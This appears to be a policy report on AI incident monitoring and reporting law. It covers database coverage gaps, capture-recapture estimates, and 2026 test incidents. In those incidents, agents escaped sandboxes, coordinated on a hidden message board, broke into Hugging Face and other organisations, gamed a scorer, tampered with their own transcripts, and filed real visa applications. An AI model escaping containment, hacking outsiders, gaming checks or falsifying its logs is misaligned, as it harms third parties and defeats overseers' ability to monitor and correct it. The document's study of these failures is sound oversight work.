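Some companies may be willing to share incidents only in private. In April 2025 MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, opened a site where they can confidentially report attacks such as voice cloning and tampering with models. Confidentiality probably brings in reports that companies would not otherwise make, but it also keeps those reports out of the public databases. The founder of the AI Incident Database argues in an essay for the database that the field is "likely at an impasse" on safety data unless companies' legal and engineering departments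 work together more closely.

Disputes can also go unrecorded when they are settled privately. When someone sues over a discriminatory hiring tool, the complaint is a public document that an editor can use. But if the company settles first, there may be no public document, and the agreement may forbid both sides from discussing the dispute. There seems to be no count of such settlements involving AI.

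The hardest events to find are those whose victims don't know that AI was involved. The OECD describes a man who spent ten days in jail after a faulty facial recognition match linked him to a handbag theft in Louisiana, although he lived in Atlanta. He knew that something had gone wrong. Another system favoured White patients over Black patients because it used the cost of past treatment as a measure of medical need. A patient who got too little help as a result could not have seen this from her own care.

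Some harms can be found only by comparing results across many people. One incident in Allmendinger and colleagues' data comes from a 2020 study in which researchers ran 19.8 hours of recordings through speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The systems got an average of 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. Any one user would have noticed some irritating mistakes but not the difference between groups. The databases include this incident because researchers tested for the disparity and published the result.

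Social media can bring in events that are too small for a newspaper to cover. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searched public posts for AI systems that acted against their users' wishes, for example by deleting data. Before merging posts about the same event, it found 895 reports that scored at least five out of nine on its scale for scheming. This approach only records events that a user notices and chooses to post about.

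### Measured gaps between countries

Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, nearly a fifth of the world's population. *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) found that between February 2020 and July 2026 African countries accounted for an average of only about 1.3% of incidents in the OECD's monitor and 4.2% of those in the AI Incident Database. Given the size of the two databases, that is at most a couple of hundred records in the first and a few dozen in the second.

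Those figures are not enough to work out how many African incidents are missing, because Africans may use AI less than people elsewhere. If incidents were proportional to population, about 18% of the records would be African. The OECD's monitor has a fourteenth of that share, and the AI Incident Database has a little under a quarter. If incidents were instead proportional to AI use, and Africa had 6% of the world's use (an invented figure), the OECD's monitor would still have less than a quarter of the expected share, but the AI Incident Database would have 70%. Nobody knows which comparison is closer to the truth, because there are no figures on AI use in each country.

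The database with human contributors has the larger share of African records. This may be because its staff scan African news sources and fact-checking services, though the two databases also define incidents differently. Most of the African records concern deepfakes, scams and other harms involving information. Iradukunda suggests that these are easier to discover than harms that spread gradually or occur inside institutions. Fact-checkers can see deepfakes because they have to circulate to have an effect.

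She considers the gap structural because the databases can only record what becomes public, and few organisations in Africa monitor AI harms. She also argues that the missing records matter outside Africa, because people around the world use the same models. Her main example is a July 2026 report on the terrorist group Boko Haram, which had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other widely available systems to help plan attacks.

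The United States is at the other end of the scale. Agarwal and Nene examined 905 AIAAIC entries in May 2024 and found that 424 (46.9%) concerned only the United States. The United Kingdom had 6.5%, China 5.9%, India 2.3% and Canada 2.0%. India has more than thirty times Canada's population but had only three more entries. The AI Incident Database had no field for country at the time, so Agarwal and Nene could not produce the same breakdown for it.

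The effect of language is harder to measure than the effect of country. Allmendinger and colleagues say that the databases overrepresent large companies from the English-speaking world, and Atherton and McGregor expect their own database to favour English-language reporting, wealthy countries and prominent companies. Neither gives a figure for the size of the bias. Even a full count of records by language would not show it, because an incident in Senegal might be recorded from a French newspaper, from an English wire story or not at all.

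### Estimating what two lists both miss

Biologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate how many animals they have not seen. They catch some fish in a lake, tag and release them, and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have tags, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that researchers have used the same method to estimate how many faults software has and how many academic papers exist on a topic.

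Let n1 be the size of the first catch, n2 the size of the second, m the number of animals in both, and N the unknown total. The tagged share of the second catch should roughly equal the tagged share of the whole population:

m / n2 ≈ n1 / N

Rearranging this gives the estimate:

N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

Each incident database counts as a catch, and an incident in both databases counts as a recapture. For example, if one database lists 400 incidents, another lists 300, and 60 appear in both, the estimated total is 400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000. Together they contain 640 different incidents (400 + 300 − 60), so about 1,360 would be missing from both.

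The formula assumes that being on one list does not make an event more likely to be on the other. Two databases that draw on the same newspapers violate this assumption. A fatal robotaxi crash that makes world headlines will probably be on both lists, and an unreported billing error on neither. The overlap, m, is then larger than chance would produce, and because m is the denominator, the estimate is too low. If events on the first list are k times as likely as the average event to be on the second, the formula gives N / k instead of N.

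If databases find incidents only through the news, the method estimates only how many incidents the news covered. In an extreme example, journalists cover 1,000 of 3,000 incidents and ignore the rest. One database picks up 400 of the covered incidents and another independently picks up 300. They should have about 120 in common (400 × 300 / 1,000), so the formula gives an estimate of 1,000. That is the correct number of incidents in the news, but it leaves out the other 2,000, and adding more databases that read the news would not help.

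Missed matches push the estimate in the other direction. If researchers don't notice that two differently worded records describe the same event, m is too small and the estimate is too high. The table shows how much the estimate changes with m for lists of 400 and 300 records.

| Incidents found on both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 40 | 3,000 |
| 60 | 2,000 |
| 120 | 1,000 |
| 150 | 800 |

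Matching records of AI incidents takes a lot of judgment. Allmendinger and colleagues instructed their model to keep two records separate when the match was uncertain, because a missed match only leaves a duplicate, whereas a false match removes an incident from the dataset. This is a sensible rule for building a dataset, but it would inflate a capture–recapture estimate. Differences in scope have the same effect, since an event that falls within the scope of only one database can never be a recapture.

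One database may even copy incidents from another. AIAAIC was among the seven largest submitters to the AI Incident Database in Agarwal and Nene's snapshot, with 25 incidents. Overlap from copying doesn't show how many events both databases have missed. MIT's tracker would be an even worse second list, because every incident in it comes from the AI Incident Database and the formula would make that database appear complete.

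Aviation researchers ran into this problem with much better data. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) describes a merged collection of air accident records. Its makers had planned to estimate how many accidents it was missing by comparing it with two global lists. They dropped the plan because the collection already included both lists, which together were the main source for about 20% of its entries. Statistical models can allow for some dependence between separate lists, but they cannot correct for comparing a collection with a list it already contains.

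There appears to be no published count of the overlap between the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. Mengesha and colleagues think the two databases' sources probably overlap substantially but give no number. Allmendinger and colleagues came closest to a count when they merged the databases in September 2026. Their merged set had 2,872 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC combined, and 6,129 more from the OECD's monitor, which had listed 9,218 incidents a few months earlier. The difference of about 3,000 does not measure the overlap. Some of the missing incidents were presumably duplicates of incidents in the other two databases, but others were repeats within the monitor or stories in which the researchers found no actual harm.

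The nearest measured example concerns lists of AI systems that governments use. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) compared national inventories with PSTW, a collection that covers several countries. In Norway, 48 systems appeared on both lists, or 24.5% of the distinct systems across the two. In France, 17 did, or 9.3%.

The French percentages imply lists of about 120 and 80 systems, so the formula would suggest a total of about 560, three times as many as the two lists contain together. This estimate assumes that the lists are independent, but a system that its ministry has publicised is probably more likely to be on both. Still, even official inventories can have little in common, although the systems they cover stay in place long enough to be counted. There is no reason to expect lists of incidents, which are brief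 and often embarrassing, to be more complete.

### Company filters in other languages

Companies could make up for thin news coverage in much of the world by monitoring how their own systems are used, but only if their filters work in the languages people use there.

There is reason to doubt that they work equally well in every language. Iradukunda cites research that found models are less safe in "low-resource" languages, which have relatively little digital text to learn from, and says that safety mechanisms do not carry over to many African languages. Her article gives no error rates. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) reports that a model asked for an email in Tamil may produce a muddled draft in English. A model that writes a language this badly may also be poor at judging whether a conversation in it is dangerous, though skill at writing does not measure skill at classifying.

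Outside the companies, detection tools seem to have similar problems. The AI Incident Database's page *Non-native English speakers* lists an incident from September 2024 in which deepfake detectors reportedly performed worse for voters in the Global South because the tools' developers had prioritized English and Western faces. The record rests on a single report. If the report is right, fact-checkers in those countries find it harder to establish that AI was involved.

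In the 2020 speech recognition study, errors in transcribing English were nearly twice as common for Black speakers as for white speakers. A company that monitors spoken conversations through automatic transcripts would pass such errors on to its text filters. Speech recognition systems have changed a great deal since then, so the figures don't show how large the gap is today.

To compare languages fairly, a company would need to know what share of dangerous conversations its filter misses in each language and what share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. Suppose a company handles a million conversations in English and a million in another language, and 1,000 in each are dangerous. Its filter catches 90% of the dangerous conversations in English and 45% in the other language. It wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones in English and 0.2% in the other language.

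| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous conversations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Caught by the filter | 900 | 450 |
| Missed | 100 | 550 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | about 500 | about 2,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 64% | 18% |

These invented numbers illustrate two ways a weak filter can mislead the company. If the company counts only the cases its reviewers confirm, danger looks half as common in the second language as in English, although it is equally common in both. If the company counts every flag, danger looks almost twice as common in the second language. The reviewers also have far more false alarms to read in that language, and the company may employ fewer people who can read it.

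The same problem affects statistics that combine all languages, such as OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for the share of weekly users whose conversations show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If OpenAI's detection misses more of these conversations in some languages than in others, the true share is higher than 0.15%, unless false alarms offset the missed cases. Even with a breakdown by language, correcting the figure would require the error rates for each language.

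## Events during training, testing and internal use

Most AI incident monitoring starts at release, including the filters that AI companies run on customers' conversations. This made sense when unreleased models were unlikely to harm outsiders. Journalists rarely hear about a company's tests, and editors of the AI Incident Database presume that errors confined to testing are out of scope. Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that lawmakers have also concentrated on deployment. They expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, and the models inside a company to be more capable than those it sells. This gap in capability could widen as companies use AI to speed up their own AI research.

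Internal models may also run with fewer safeguards. A company testing how well a model can break into computers has to switch off the classifiers that normally block such attempts, or it would be testing the classifiers instead. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did this in tests that went wrong in 2026. Both later concluded that the safeguards on their released products would have caught the main incidents.

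### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity problems, and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the activity came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A safety review tied to a product launch would therefore never have covered that model.

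The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives most of these dates:

- May 12: During a training run, an agent that needs a missing file leaves a note for other agents on an internal server. More agents find the notes and add their own, which creates an improvised message board.
- May 26: Agents reach the internet despite the restrictions. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI notices activity on the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.
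- June 27: A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym test and the message board, but the staff on call advise that the test does not have to stop.
- July 5: The server has failed under heavy use by agents, and responders discover that someone has taken administrator-level control of it. They take it offline and rebuild it, which also wipes the message board.
- July 7: OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests.
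- July 8: Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board.
- July 11 to 13: Agents break into Hugging Face, run code on 41 of its servers and download four private code repositories.
- July 16: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, which it detected earlier that week, and announces that it has informed law enforcement.
- July 17: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data.
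- July 19: An alert about unusual account activity prompts OpenAI to investigate. More than two hours later, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.
- July 20: OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and calls the company. The two compare evidence and connect their investigations.
- July 21: OpenAI publicly discloses that its models were responsible.

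Hugging Face detected the attack first, using language models to sort through its security data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly attributed the intrusion to autonomous agents, but the company did not know which model the agents used. Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked its requests to analyse the attack because they did not distinguish investigators from attackers, so the company used an open-weight model instead.

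OpenAI (2026) wrote in its July 21 statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the July 19 alert, but that alert concerned activity inside OpenAI that played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach nine days after it began because its agents had gone on to attack OpenAI itself.

A team at OpenAI saw some of the behaviour in May and responders saw more in June, so of the four steps between an event and a record, recognition failed rather than observation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July 5 security incident did not realise that the message board existed or understand its significance. They fixed a compromised server and restarted the tests.

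No American reporting law clearly applied. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, although OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

### What the investigations found

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

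METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI reported that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

METR also concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had written in July that they did it to obtain test solutions, but according to METR they already had a way to generate the answers. The agents expected the scorer to check whether they had solved each task in the intended way. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

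Some agents altered the records of their own actions. METR found successful tampering in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all of it on a small scale. Investigators rely on transcripts, which log an agent's reasoning and actions, to work out what happened. These agents were trying to deceive the scorer, but the same technique could also mislead investigators.

METR's account is incomplete because OpenAI set the scope, which covered June 26 to July 13 and excluded the events in May, the break-in at OpenAI on July 19 and OpenAI's own response. Almost all the transcripts METR read dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR stated that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where its report noted otherwise. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they had to delegate much of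 the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

It is still unclear why the warnings in May and June did not lead to a stronger response. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered one and is reviewing how it handled them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders can't tell how strongly those instructions encouraged the agents to persist.

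OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and evaluation. Previously it had concentrated on models its staff used for coding. The new system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI calculates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitoring, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the system would catch a different kind of incident.

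### Incidents that other developers found

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its old test logs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access. The review began on July 23, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents.

In each case, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of hidden information. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests had left the connection open. Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, it took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic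 managed to contact two of the three organisations before publishing its findings, and neither had noticed anything.

A fourth incident, from January 2026, was discovered in August, when Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR to investigate. Anthropic explained in September that its first search had relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

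That result is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that nothing else happened. A search that catches only 70% of such incidents would find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The four incidents also aren't an independent test of the second search, because both searches used AI to find suspicious behaviour and could have missed the same kind of case.

Claude's own reasoning can also mislead an AI reviewer. Anthropic tested new monitors that examine transcripts after the event, and they missed the incident involving the malicious software because they accepted Claude's statement that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic itself had given Claude's apparent belief as the main explanation for the incidents and called them closer to operational failures. By September, Anthropic had concluded that Claude had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had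 acted recklessly.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate incident, which the UK government's AI Security Institute found while testing Claude Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute published its own report on August 4, so the public record did not depend on Anthropic's decision to disclose.

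Meta also confirmed in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that a model had hacked a real system during testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the confirmation but does not explain how Meta found the incident or how long that took. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, until a newspaper asked for comment. It also describes an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox, and later apologised.

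In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic had asked the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted it there, as Hoefer recounts. The department did not process any of the applications and reported no damage to its systems.

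Anthropic discovered the visa applications itself. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (2026), relaying a report by Axios, dates the discovery to late September, so the first application had gone unnoticed for about four months or more. Anthropic disclosed the incident in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, bypassed restrictions on data and worked around limits on its web access. It did not name the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The State Department disclosed the number of visa applications.

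The table compares the incidents for which dates are available, including the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the developer disclosed it publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 21 |
| First three Anthropic incidents | Earliest in April | By July 24 | July 30 |
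| Fourth Anthropic incident | January | August | September 9 |
| Anthropic model files visa applications | May and August | Late September | October 9 |
| Anthropic model sends false police tip | July | Late September | October |

These companies usually disclosed an incident within a few weeks of finding it and understanding their part in it. Most of the delay came before then, as with the police tip. A rule that counts the reporting deadline from discovery could even reward a company for checking its logs less often.

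More such events probably exist. METR has documented dozens of cases across the major AI companies in which agents clearly violated their developers' or users' intentions, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. METR wants companies to log these cases systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Regular reviews would at least let a company check its own records without waiting for an embarrassing incident at a competitor.

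### The US federal response

The visa applications led to the first federal demand for incident reports. On October 9, the White House's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force after the administration's name for AI, declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and act quickly to repair any harm. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, first reported the demand, and Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described it as the task force's first "action".

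The demand applies to all AI companies and is not limited to released products. The task force called compliance a national security obligation, but Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, notes that its statement did not specify any penalties or means of enforcement. Fischer and Presta add that no federal law clearly requires companies to report when their models break out of a test. It is therefore unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the demand, though companies that want federal contracts or good relations with the White House may comply anyway.

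"Immediately" is also hard to interpret without a definition of an incident or of when the reporting period starts. Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications on October 8, roughly a week or two after finding them but five months after the first one. A company could comply by reporting promptly after discovery and still leave the affected agency uninformed for months.

A few days later, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process through which AI developers could alert federal officials to breaches, hacks and other incidents. The process could specify what developers have to report, how soon and to whom, but it would not by itself create a penalty for failing to report.

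The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published their guidance on training and evaluation incidents, the source of the term "control near-miss". Though voluntary, the guidance is much more precise than the task force's demand. According to Hoefer, it defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions and compromises the limits or oversight its operator put in place. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

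Under that definition, OpenAI could have had something to report in May, when agents got around the restrictions on internet access, or at the latest in late June, when they took control of the server. Neither event had yet led to the break-in at Hugging Face. The visa applications appear to fit the definition too. The first four Anthropic incidents are harder to classify, because a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open and the instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic could argue that Claude had not compromised any control, although it had broken into real organisations.

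The definition excludes cases caused mainly by an outsider's instructions, such as commands an attacker hides in a web page that an agent reads. This separates deliberate attacks from failures of control. Telling the two apart requires an investigation, so a company that waits for certainty could delay its report.

Under the guidance, companies should also preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, identify the root cause and strengthen their controls before they restart a system. The logging advice is particularly relevant to the Hugging Face case, where some agents had altered their own transcripts. The guidance's channels also cover near misses, which the broad White House demand does not clearly include.

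### Whether reporting discourages hard tests

The main objection to reporting test events is that it could lead companies to test less. The most revealing tests give a capable model a difficult goal and remove its usual safeguards, so they are also the most likely to produce an embarrassing incident. A company could have fewer incidents to report if it chose easier tests or didn't read its logs closely.

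Disclosure has brought political and legal trouble to the companies that tried it. After Anthropic searched its own records and reported what it found, the administration described the company's use of government systems as fraudulent. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the same week it published its technical report, and other states had asked the company to preserve documents. Hoefer points out that a candid report can also help anyone suing or prosecuting the company. METR's investigators acknowledged considering whether their report might discourage other developers from letting outsiders investigate, and said this affected some of their editorial decisions.

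But disclosure also led to more scrutiny of past tests. Anthropic reviewed its own because OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach, and found victims who did not know of the break-ins. Companies also need hard tests because they cannot choose suitable safeguards for a model without knowing what it can do. The objection is most convincing when testing is optional and only the companies that test have to report.

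Arnold and Llerena therefore want reporting duties to come with minimum requirements for risk assessments. If every frontier developer has to run demanding tests, a company cannot avoid reportable findings by skipping them. But someone would have to keep the requirements up to date, because a test that is hard for one generation of models may be easy for the next.

They also recommend periodic reports on internal models. A company could describe its tests and incidents every few months rather than file a full report after each one, which would reduce paperwork and the pressure to rush an assessment before a launch. It would still need to give immediate notice of a few severe events, but could send the details once it had the situation under control. A quarterly report would have been far too slow for Hugging Face, which needed to know which credentials the agents had taken.

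Periodic reports would be more useful if they included the number of tests as well as the number of incidents. Otherwise, a company that runs 10 easy tests and has no incidents looks safer than one that runs 10,000 hard tests and has five. Rates can also mislead when the tests differ. The UK institute found unsanctioned behaviour in 21% of its runs, while the three incidents in Anthropic's first review involved six runs out of 141,006, or 0.004%. The institute was running one challenge with the internet deliberately switched on, whereas Anthropic's total covered a wide range of tests, so the rates do not show that one set of tests was thousands of times more dangerous.

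Arnold and Llerena would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, which would keep a company that looks hard for problems from appearing worse than its competitors. Anonymised reports would be a poor substitute for telling the people affected, since a hacked company would not learn from an anonymous entry in a government summary that it should change its passwords. The law could require companies to notify victims directly while keeping the wider report confidential.

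GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports. Aviation's confidential reporting system works on a similar principle. Deciding how far the protection should extend is difficult. A company protected only from regulatory fines may still keep quiet for fear of private lawsuits. With full protection, a company that carelessly left a dangerous test connected to the internet could escape responsibility by reporting the result. A narrower version could stop regulators from using the report itself as evidence while leaving them free to act on facts they establish independently.

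Alongside this protection, GovAI calls for independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator. Hugging Face could see that agents were attacking it, but had to wait for OpenAI to find out whose they were.

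## The harm threshold in California, New York and Illinois law

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's SB 53 was the only state law in force that required frontier developers to report incidents. New York had enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, and Illinois's governor had signed a third, SB 315, on July 6, five days before the break-in began. The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and so does New York's. Arnold and Llerena found that all three laws use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", the event that developers must report, so any gap in California's definition will soon exist in all three states.

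### What counts as a critical safety incident

The definition has four categories. They appear in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill's final version for a hearing that September:

1. Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters) without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
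2. A "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did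 it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

The first three categories require actual harm, and they treat injuries differently from financial losses. If a model escaped control and broke one person's wrist, the event would be covered, but if it destroyed $900 million of property and hurt nobody, the event would be covered only if it met the conditions on deception.

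Whether a model's behavior counts as a critical safety incident can also depend on luck. In July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, apparently without hurting anyone. If officers had acted on the tip and injured someone, the same behavior might have qualified.

### Deadlines and what a report contains

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. According to a release from the Illinois Senate Democrats, developers in Illinois must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, and must report some incidents within 24 hours.

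Read literally, California's 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent dangers does not cover a model that is out of control and about to hurt people, because loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only once it has killed or injured someone. The committee proposed the deadline in July 2025, when the bill still covered some events that caused no harm. Lawmakers later narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident but kept the deadline.

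The report itself can be very short. The statute, which the legal site Counsel Stack reproduces, asks for four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- "a short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it involved internal use of a frontier model

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from anyone else.

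These reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 1, 2027, it must produce an annual summary that combines the reports and removes identifying details. Until then, the public has no official count of critical safety incidents.

If the breach had qualified, OpenAI's report would have been due on August 4, 15 days after the company traced the attack to its own agents. The company's July 21 public statement probably contained most of what the state would have received. Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a short report would leave unanswered, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, what incentives the agents had and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before, as it had in May.

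### Testing the breach against the definition

The breach does not fit the first three categories. It killed and injured nobody, which rules out the categories on model weights and loss of control. It comes closer to a catastrophic risk in one respect, because a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is listed as conduct that can create one. But Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited, and the threshold is $1 billion.

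They divide the remaining category, the fourth, into three elements, the first of which is deception. In July, they thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by getting around its restrictions and trying to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents might instead have been using every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

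METR's August finding that some agents had tampered with their transcripts strengthened the evidence of deception. But OpenAI could argue that the automated scorer the agents were trying to fool is neither a control nor a form of monitoring.

Second, the deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena consider this condition arguably met, because OpenAI's test measured hacking skill in a closed environment and was not meant to provoke an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* instead reports that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running".

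Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better than KQED's. The exception covers evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deceptive techniques, and a hacking test is not designed to elicit those. KQED's reading would exclude most of what happens during a company's safety tests from the fourth category.

The third element, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. The breach showed that agents could attack a company without human help. But Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in AI also increase the possible consequences of a model's actions, and they consider this event far from mass injury or destruction. Still, an event that does little damage can be good evidence of a danger. The definition gives no baseline for judging whether a risk has materially increased, so the answer depends heavily on who is judging.

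All three elements must be present, so moderate doubt about each one makes a duty to report unlikely. If each element independently had a 60% chance of being met, the chance that OpenAI had to report would be about 22% (0.6³ ≈ 0.22). Arnold and Llerena also object that a company often can't tell whether a model deceived it, or whether the risk has grown, before someone investigates. Reports are supposed to provide that information, but the developer needs it to know whether a report is due.

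Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported in September that California officials had decided the breach did not meet the threshold. No official or legal commentator appears to have argued publicly that SB 53 required a report. Arnold and Llerena come closest. They think the first two elements may have been met, but conclude that reporting was arguably not mandatory.

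The day before OpenAI took responsibility for the breach, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A post on GitHub is unlikely to injure anyone, so the deception category is again the only one that could apply.

KQED notes that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches. A company hacked by an AI agent may therefore have to disclose the breach even though the company that ran the agent does not.

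### How the definition became narrower

SB 53 was broader two months before it passed. The table compares the version in the committee's July 2025 analysis with the final text.

| Category | July 2025 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Unauthorized access, modification or copying | The same, but only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 100 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
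| Loss of control | Causes death, bodily injury or damage to "rights in money or property" | Causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | The same, but only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach under the July version. Loss of control was reportable if it caused anyone to lose money or damaged their property, with no minimum amount, and Hugging Face presumably had to pay for an investigation and repairs. The deception category did not yet include the element that Arnold and Llerena consider hardest to satisfy.

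The lower threshold for catastrophic risk, by contrast, widened the definition. But it makes little difference to what state officials learn, because they would hear about 51 deaths without a report from the developer.

Under the change to the first category, a company would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had stolen the weights of its most capable model unless the theft led to a death or an injury. By then the thieves could have been using the model for months. Arnold and Llerena want companies to be required to report model theft and loss of control even when neither has caused harm.

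New York's bill changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered events that provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. These included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, the theft or escape of its weights, and a critical failure of technical controls. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a very similar list.

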